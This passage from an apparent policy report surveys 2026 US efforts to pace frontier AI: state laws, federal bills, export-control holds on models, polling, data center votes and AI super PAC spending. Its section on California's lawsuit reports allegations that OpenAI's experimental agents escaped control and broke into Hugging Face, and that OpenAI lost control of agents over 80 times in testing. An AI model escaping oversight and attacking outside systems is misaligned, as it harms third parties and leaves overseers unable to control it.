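One objection is that a company that wants to slow down can do so. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) raises it, but notes that competition, profit and pressure from the White House all push the other way. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that their appeals were an election-season stunt or a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that would benefit the companies themselves. Sacks did not support a slowdown himself, and had spent the day promoting the argument that it would let America's adversaries catch up.

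Other critics suspected a commercial motive. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that Anthropic published its June post days after filing confidentially to sell shares to the public. Some people have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by warning how powerful they are. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei's essay amounted to a case for concentrating power in Anthropic. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* describes the suspicion that large companies want rules to keep out smaller rivals as "a charge, not a proven motive".

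A company in the lead has another reason to favor a slowdown, because it could help preserve the current rankings. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning that competition, and asked why the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

The most damaging accusation is that companies publicly ask for rules while privately lobbying against them. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, said technology companies had long paid lobbyists to do the opposite of what their messages implied. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. Those efforts undercut OpenAI's own chief scientist, Pachocki, who had named outside auditors as one way to enforce safety standards.

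OpenAI told Axios it was developing safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents to the public. This shows some willingness to act voluntarily but does not answer Bores' criticism. Altman also said OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for a law or an antitrust exemption. He postponed the company's stock market listing beyond 2026, saying it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company.

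Anthropic's main defense is that pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the broader public deliberation it considers necessary. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) repeats this passage. Amodei also thinks American companies can slow down, even together, only by as much as their lead over China. If they slowed by more, he wrote, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would overtake them. This is a serious objection to a pause among American companies, but a much weaker one to the marchers' proposal, which would not begin until Chinese developers had stopped too.

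### The position in December 2026

No developer appears to have made the full commitment by early December 2026. Amodei had moved further away from it on November 30, when he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the last of these.

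The marchers' condition addresses only one of those reasons. A pause that included China would not give China the lead, but Amodei could still think that it would sacrifice too much medical research, or that it was unnecessary because careful development could be safe enough. He and the marchers therefore disagree partly about whether a pause would be good at all, and promises from his rivals would not resolve that disagreement.

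Anthropic announced two unilateral measures on the same day. It will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. It also delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the 14-day wait could lengthen over time.

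Amodei wants a law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days is less than a quarter as long. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thought Amodei needed to stop the car but was only offering to slow from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. Häggström assumed for the sake of argument that six more generations of models would be enough to reach a critical level of capability, in which case the 14-day waits would add 84 days in total.

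The delayed training run is a more substantial concession, because it directly postpones a more capable model. Investors did not seem troubled, and Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day. The six-week delay is short enough that the company may expect to keep its lead. In the first week of December, it was too soon to tell whether a rival would use the time to catch up.

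## State laws and federal action in the United States

Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would bind Anthropic's rivals only if lawmakers imposed it. American lawmakers had several chances to restrict frontier developers between 2024 and 2026, often with strong support in polls, but the laws they passed mostly require disclosure. The federal government did hold back some of the most capable models in the summer of 2026, but it did so through a private letter and an informal request, neither of which went to a vote in any legislature.

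### California's SB 1047

In 2024, the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have regulated only models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded a compute threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). A compute threshold is a limit on the amount of calculation used to train a model.

Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down completely. It would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year. These duties could have slowed development, because some applied before training and one could have blocked a finished model's release.

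Poll results on the bill depended heavily on who was asking. The AI Policy Institute, which favors regulation, found in August 2024 that 70 percent of Californians supported it and 13 percent opposed it. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, described it differently and found 28 percent in favor and 46 percent against. Most respondents probably had no view of the bill until the pollster described it.

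OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz all opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Anthropic asked for changes, and legislators made several of them. They dropped a proposed state agency for frontier models and the threat of perjury charges. They also removed most of the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred, though he could still have asked a court to stop a dangerous activity. Anthropic then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

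The legislature passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models regardless of how people used them, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Public support had helped the bill in the legislature but gave Newsom little reason to sign it, because he was in his last term and few Californians were likely to judge a politician mainly on AI.

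### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener. In New York, Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The act takes effect in January 2027.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act (as amended) |
|---|---|---|---|
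| Who it covers | Developers of models above 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP that earn over $500 million a year |
| Main duties | Safety plan, shutdown capability, yearly audit | Published safety framework, report with each new model, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protection | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
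| Highest penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Ban on releasing a dangerous model | Yes | No | No |

Both laws lost their more demanding provisions before taking effect. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required outside audits starting in 2030. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Supporters of the bill cited a poll in which 84 percent of New Yorkers favored it, but Hochul insisted on a text much closer to California's after technology investors and trade groups lobbied against the original.

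Anthropic endorsed SB 53, while several trade groups opposed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that had signed up to comparable federal or European rules as complying with California's. Companies have generally fought audits and limits on release harder than disclosure, which is a small burden because most already published some kind of safety framework.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also enacted a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It defends this approach, arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed rules and that mandatory transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. SB 53 lets the state fine a company for breaking its own published framework, but the state can't use this power against a company for failing to pause if the company never promised to. Anthropic left binding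 safeguards out of the framework it wrote for California.

### California's suit against OpenAI

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The next month, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating it by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework did not require them in that case. The dispute resembled the earlier ones over voluntary promises, except that the state could now impose a fine.

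California's biggest action so far relies on older laws. On November 16, 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes. It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models and tested them in an environment it knew was flawed, while assuring the public that it kept the models under strict control.

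According to the complaint, OpenAI missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face reported it. OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but Bonta says it has refused to describe these incidents in detail. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta began investigating after the attack, which he calls "entirely foreseeable".

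These are allegations, and the case had barely begun by early December. It could still affect the speed of development more than SB 53 does, because it concerns what OpenAI does internally before releasing a model. If a judge ordered OpenAI to secure its test environment before running more experiments, the order would directly delay research. Bonta is an elected official, so public alarm may have encouraged him to bring the case, but he also had a specific attack on another company to base it on.

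### Preemption

Federal law can override, or preempt, state law. Preemption could give AI companies a single standard instead of rules that differ from state to state. If that standard is weak, preemption could also remove the only binding rules they face.

In 2025, the House of Representatives voted to block most state regulation of AI for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by a vote of 99 to 1. In an executive order that December, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court that the law is invalid or get Congress to override it.

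In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a shorter ban on state AI laws. For three years, their draft Great American AI Act would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

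The wording matters because state rules on AI development are the ones most likely to slow it. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reported that California lawmakers introduced bills on December 7 that would place a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and require emergency shutdown plans. The June draft could conflict with some of the new California proposals if Congress passed it as written, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). But nobody had formally introduced the draft.

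In September, Senate negotiators considered a draft that would have let the government block unsafe models and given AI companies a legal duty of care, in exchange for overriding state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). By December, the leading proposals in Congress would have given the government similar power without overriding stronger state laws. Opponents of preemption had therefore kept the states free to act, but they had not yet won a federal law.

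### The models the government held back

The Trump administration took office opposed to heavy regulation of AI. It changed course in 2026 as new models became better at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. On June 2, Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary program for developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for every customer that evening.

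Anthropic believed the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the technique had found only minor vulnerabilities and that other public models could find them too. It added that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

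Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, later testified that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He would not confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House beforehand. He also said other departments had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

The order's legal basis was doubtful. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a license for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States can count as an export, but only if the company gives that person the technology itself. Fable's users see its answers but not its weights or code. The department had also treated cloud computing as a service outside these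 rules.

Commerce could reply that foreign developers can train their own models on many of another model's answers, a process called distillation. According to the essay, this reply is unconvincing because the same rules don't treat releasing a finished program as releasing its source code, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from the program. One company sued over the order on June 23, while Anthropic complied without going to court.

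On June 26, the government let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Everyone regained access to Fable 5 on July 1, 19 days after the order. In exchange, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities early access to future frontier models and to assign research teams to the government's security concerns (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

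Two White House offices asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to limit GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners because the model had "Mythos-like" capabilities, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI agreed and began a restricted preview on June 26. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) carried out further tests, and Quartz (2026) reported that the public release began on July 9, after a 13-day delay.

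OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary, but the government had just forced Anthropic's models offline. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. Critics quoted in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) called this a "backdoor licensing regime" with no published criteria or right of appeal.

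Voters had no direct part in either decision. Congress did not vote, and the public learned of the order to Anthropic only after the company received it. Officials acted on fears about hackers and foreign governments, not in response to a campaign for slower AI. They therefore moved much faster than any legislature had, but they could lift the restrictions just as quickly, and did so once they were satisfied with the safeguards.

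### Delayed release and delayed development

Anthropic and OpenAI had already trained these models, and the government did not stop them from training the next ones. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight weeks after GPT-5.6 reached the public. A developer that can't sell a model can still use it to write code and run experiments for its successor. The order did interfere slightly with Anthropic's research, because its foreign employees could not use the two models.

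OpenAI gave up more research capacity after the break-in at Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI deactivated an internal prototype that had taken part in the break-in and restricted researchers' access to it. OpenAI had never planned to sell that model, so a rule about public releases would not have covered it.

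Holding back a release can still slow development indirectly, because the developer loses revenue that could have paid for more computing power and rivals can't copy a model they can't use. Delays of two or three weeks are probably too short for either effect to matter much. Longer delays would also leave the public knowing less about what companies had built, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, such secrecy makes restraint harder to maintain.

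### Three federal bills and a voluntary accord

The heads of the leading companies wanted a more predictable system but disagreed about its form. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* compares their proposals from the summer of 2026. Amodei wanted a federal agency with the power, from its first day, to block releases. Hassabis preferred an industry-funded standards body, supervised by the government, that would begin with voluntary reviews. Altman proposed an international forum led by the United States. Critics feared that such rules would protect the companies that had asked for them, because large companies could comply much more easily than start-ups.

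Congress was slow to act. None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence and Senator John Kennedy proposed an AI "kill switch", but senators said that none of these bills was advancing (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

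Three more detailed proposals were under consideration by December 4. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ in how much control they would give the government.

| Proposal | Who would test models | Power over release | Power over development |
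|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised), Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organizations | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards | No direct limit on pace |
| MONITOR Act, Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organizations | Developer needs approval before release | No direct limit on pace |
| SAFE AI Act (draft), Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Can limit growth in capabilities or in the resources used to develop models |

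The MONITOR Act would require a developer to wait for permission to release a model even if nobody had found a problem. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration was already doing. Under the revised FRONTIER Act, a developer could release its model unless the government stepped in. In July, Obernolte had sponsored the original version, which was meant to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). He had not signed on to the revision, which leaves stronger state laws in place.

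The SAFE AI Act is the proposal that bears most directly on the speed of AI development. Evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, closing a gap in the summer's restrictions. CAISI could also require companies to keep a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people. Violations would bring civil penalties, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

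Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as it passed. Developers could release several new generations of models in those 18 months. The act was the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. All three will expire if they have not passed when the next Congress begins on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

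The White House preferred a voluntary approach. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, not only systems that outperform humans at nearly everything. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

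These deadlines will probably arrive long before Congress acts, and outside auditors may find dangers that a company would rather ignore. But the commitments are voluntary, so an auditor who finds a serious problem cannot use them to stop a model. The government might respond with another export control letter, on the same uncertain legal basis. The bills would give it clear authority to intervene.

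### Whether a national law would handicap American companies

Opponents of binding limits say that an American law would hold back American companies while foreign ones carried on. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in September that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters", Axios reported. This argument is weak against a law that only requires safety reports, because they cost so little, but it is much stronger against the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth.

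Supporters can reply that most frontier developers are American, so one law would slow the leaders together without any of them losing ground to another. The United States also has unusual influence over other countries' access to chips. Nvidia is an American company, and TSMC and ASML depend on American technology, which has let Washington limit what they supply to China. Congress could therefore slow American developers and tighten chip controls on their Chinese rivals at the same time.

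This control is incomplete. Chinese companies already have many advanced chips, and members of Congress spent the first week of December questioning Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that may have reached China through another company. American law also can't stop a Chinese developer from training a model in China, and anyone can download the models that Chinese companies publish.

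Slower American progress would give Chinese developers less to copy, but they would still catch up eventually if they kept going. How much a delay would set back the United States therefore depends on how long it lasts compared with the American lead. An indefinite halt would outlast a lead of several months, but a wait of 60 to 90 days before each new model is used for research could fit within it, at least at first.

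## American voters in 2026, from data centers to the midterm elections

By December 2026, Congress had passed none of the proposed limits on frontier AI, although most Americans thought the technology was moving too fast. In November, voters restricted data centers in dozens of towns and elected a Congress that may be harder on the industry. It is less clear that either result will slow the training of new models.

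### What Americans tell pollsters

In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, 8 percent too slowly and about a quarter at the right pace. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans thought it was developing too quickly.

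Opinion seems to have been much the same before the summer's break-in at Hugging Face. In February, 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent said too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Pew counted people who were unsure separately, so the two polls aren't exactly comparable, but they show no sign of a surge in concern.

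Wording can change poll results a lot, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruited people at random. In all five, more people were negative than positive about AI. In Pew's June survey, 52 percent were more concerned than excited and 9 percent were more excited than concerned, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021.

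Many people also say they worry about extinction. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 38 percent of respondents were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But the pollster named the danger and asked only how much it concerned them, so the answers don't show how many had thought about it before the poll.

### Why wide support produces little law

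Other issues mattered more than AI to people's votes. The economy, health care and the war with Iran led voters' priorities in Gallup's pre-election survey (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*). Half of registered voters called the economy "extremely important", and half said the same of health care (Khatib, 2026, *Key Issues Shaping American Voters' Choices*). AP-NORC also found that the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI (EconoTimes, 2026, *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms*).

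The salience of AI matters to politicians because it affects how many people would switch their votes over the issue, even if the share who think AI is moving too fast stays the same. In a hypothetical congressional district, 300,000 people vote, and 64 percent of them, or 192,000, think AI is moving too fast. If one in 50 of those 192,000 would switch from the incumbent to the challenger over AI, 3,840 votes move and the gap between the candidates shrinks by 7,680. An incumbent who was going to win by 12,000 would still win and could ignore them. If one in 25 would switch, the gap shrinks by 15,360 and the incumbent loses.

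Companies care a great deal about laws that would restrict them and can pay lobbyists to follow every amendment, which most voters can't do. A legislature can therefore satisfy public demand for "AI regulation" with a disclosure law and drop the provisions that might have delayed a model, as California and New York did.

Voters who do care about AI may also not know which party to reward. In the AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more and 39 percent trusted neither. This gives both parties some reason to compete for those voters. Holly Elmore feared that one side would reject the cause. That had not happened by the fall of 2026, but the 22-point gap between the parties on the speed of AI suggests it still could.

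### The 2025 petition against superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hundreds of prominent people signed at the launch, and the total passed 100,000 before the end of the year. The signers included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

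The institute also commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults, in which 64 percent said that superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proven safe. Only 5 percent favored fast development with little regulation. The institute was campaigning for a ban and may have chosen questions that favored its position, but the results are consistent with those of pollsters with no stake in the answer.

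The petition demanded much more than most campaigns do, but it was not binding. Signing takes a minute, and people outside the United States could sign too. Still, it showed that a ban had supporters on both the left and the right, which is useful to a politician who is afraid of being the first to propose one.

### Local opposition to data centers

A data center is a much more immediate concern than superintelligence for the people who live near it. It may raise their electricity bills, and they know which local officials have to approve it. In March 2026, 65 percent of Americans opposed building an AI data center in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026). A later poll cited by EconoTimes found 72 percent opposed.

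Much of this opposition depends on money. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37 percent supported a new data center in their area and 28 percent opposed it. Support fell to 23 percent if the center would add $5 to their monthly energy bill, and to 12 percent if it would add $50. More people chose higher electricity costs than job losses as their biggest concern.

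On November 3, 2026, voters decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, in ten states by CNBC's count (quoted in Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the industry lost all but one. It won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Across all the measures, 77 percent of voters rejected data center development (Mahoney, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026). The national figure would probably be lower, because more than half of the votes were held after residents petitioned for them, and residents petition where they are already angry about data centers.

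Ten cities and villages in Ohio amended their charters to limit data centers, with the support of a bipartisan group called Conserve Ohio (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). A charter amendment is much harder to abandon than a company's promise, because the town usually has to hold another vote to repeal it, but it covers only that town. Two of the ten, Pataskala and Granville, are near New Albany, where Meta has a very large AI campus that the new limits do not apply to.

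Some of the governors elected in November want to go further. Keisha Lance Bottoms of Georgia and Hannah Pingree of Maine have called for statewide pauses on data center construction. Gina Hinojosa, who won in Texas, had urged her opponent to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. None of the three had taken office by early December. In Georgia, Democrats also won control of the commission that regulates electric utilities, so they will have a say in how much data centers pay for power.

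### How much capacity the opposition stopped

Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition to data centers, counted $64 billion worth of American projects that opponents had helped block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. It counted another $98 billion over the following three months. These totals make the movement look more powerful than it was, because they combine canceled projects with postponed ones. Opponents blocked only $18 billion of the first $64 billion outright.

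Heatmap, an energy news site, counted only cancellations and found that at least 25 data center projects were canceled in 2025 after local opposition, four times as many as the year before. The canceled projects would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as four or five large nuclear reactors produce. Heatmap was tracking roughly 770 planned data centers, so the opposition stopped about 3 percent of them in a year. The figure for 2026 is probably higher because of the many new restrictions.

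Even 3 percent may overstate the loss, because developers often explore several sites for one project and some proposals would have failed anyway. Nobody appears to have counted how many of the canceled projects moved elsewhere. In August 2025, Tucson's city council unanimously rejected Project Blue, a large project, but the developer went ahead with plans to build it just outside the city without city water. Microsoft dropped a site in Caledonia, Wisconsin, that fall and said it would look for another in the region. A few months later, the nearby village of Mount Pleasant approved 15 more data centers for the company, though Microsoft might have built those anyway.

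The effect on frontier AI is even smaller. Data centers also store files and stream video, and a company short of space can give its most important training run priority over other work. Nvidia has more customers than it can supply, as Yudkowsky pointed out, so chips intended for a blocked site can go to another. Local bans could limit frontier development if they spread to whole states and the remaining sites ran short of electricity. So far they have mainly made construction slower and more expensive.

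### Two networks of political committees

AI companies and their backers also tried to influence who would write the rules. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Two networks drew most of the attention, each with one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and federal preemption of state laws. Greg Brockman and his wife helped fund it, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million.

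Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Its donors include Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to an affiliated nonprofit on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. The candidates who favored regulation therefore depended partly on money from a frontier developer. Stronger safeguards are a much smaller request than a pause, which Amodei opposes.

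### Alex Bores's primary

The two networks spent most heavily on the Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million attacking Alex Bores, one of several candidates and a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, which is 42 percent of everything the two networks spent on primaries.

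Bores had warned that the attacks would discourage other lawmakers from regulating AI (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). On June 23 he finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future kept Bores, its target, out of Congress but did not get a representative who opposed regulation.

The result is weak evidence of how well the money worked. Bores's supporters outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one and he still lost, but he might have done worse without their spending. Voters also had other reasons to choose between the candidates, including Bores's past job at Palantir. He later said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

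The campaign against him was also meant as a warning. It did not deter every member of Congress, since several proposed stronger federal bills in the following months. Others may have kept quiet to avoid the same treatment, but there is no way to know how many.

### The November results

After the primaries, the AI committees mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that by late October, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Observers told him that the committees had realized how unpopular AI had become. That month, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

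The table shows some of the contests where AI money was largest or the two sides' interests were clearest. The November figures come from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). Stan gives a higher figure for South Carolina, $4.8 million. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative group that promotes AI, and Guardrails Alliance describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger regulation.

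| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.1 million for Darline Graham (R) | Graham lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (R) | Rogers lost |
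| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (R) | Collins lost |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary. Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her in November | Buckhout lost |

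The results don't show that voters punished candidates for taking the AI industry's money, even though Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Every Republican in the table lost, including Marques, who had the support of the network that wants more regulation. Democrats won control of Congress that night, and a Republican in a close race was likely to lose whatever voters thought of AI.

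To separate the effects of AI money and party, researchers would have to compare these Republicans with similar ones in similar districts who lacked that backing, and there are probably too few races for a firm answer. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats in key contests, while Ruddock cautions that one issue rarely decides a statewide campaign. Abdul El-Sayed, who won Michigan's Senate seat, linked data centers to the cost of living, which was already voters' main concern.

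The committees' win rates can be just as misleading. Fairshake, a network funded by the cryptocurrency industry, served as a model for the AI groups. Its candidates won all 74 races where they were favored but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). A group that gives money to likely winners will have a high win rate even if its money doesn't affect any race. The money may still buy some goodwill from the winners.

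The local ballot measures are better evidence of what voters wanted than the congressional races, because they were only about data centers. The safest conclusion from the congressional races is that tens of millions of dollars did not protect the industry's allies. That could make the next Congress less afraid of offending AI companies. Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would have to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas". Subpoenas would force companies to disclose more about what they are doing, but Congress would have to pass a law to slow the companies down.

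### Whether campaigners should build a broad coalition

People who fear superintelligence are a small part of the public, but they can form a larger group by allying with unions, parents and people who live near data centers. Irreplaceable chose this approach for its October walkout, and its partners include a nurses' union. A legislator who could ignore 200 marchers worried about extinction may pay attention to the union.

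The partners might then settle for something other than a slowdown. A resident worried about bills and water can be satisfied if the company pays for its own power and uses a different cooling system. In January 2026, Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity to cover its data centers' costs and to replenish more water than they use. It could keep both promises and train just as many models. Nurses may want limits on AI in hospitals, which would not affect frontier training either. If Congress passed such rules, members could say they had dealt with AI, and the campaigners who wanted a slowdown would have used their moment of greatest influence to win what their partners wanted.

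Supporters of broad coalitions can answer that the narrow campaign had little chance of passing its own law in 2026. People who join over electricity prices also learn which companies are involved and how to lobby their representatives, and some will come to share the larger worry. The two groups' interests overlap in places. A statewide moratorium would restrict the supply of computing power whatever its supporters' motives, and both groups oppose a federal law that would stop states from acting.

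A coalition is most useful to people who want slower frontier development if its members agree on at least one demand that would affect the pace. The organizers of the walkout asked for a freeze, but it would be more informative to know how many of the 18 partners would have rejected a deal on jobs or power bills that didn't include one.

### Whether demanding a pause is bad politics

Some people who want stricter rules think campaigners should not ask for a pause. A candidate who calls for a pause has to explain what would happen if China kept going, and opponents can portray every smaller proposal as a step toward shutting the industry down. Voters may want AI to slow down without wanting to lose its benefits. Rejecting a pause also takes up time that legislators could spend on audits or liability. On this view, campaigners should ask for what they can get now and return for more after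 the next incident.

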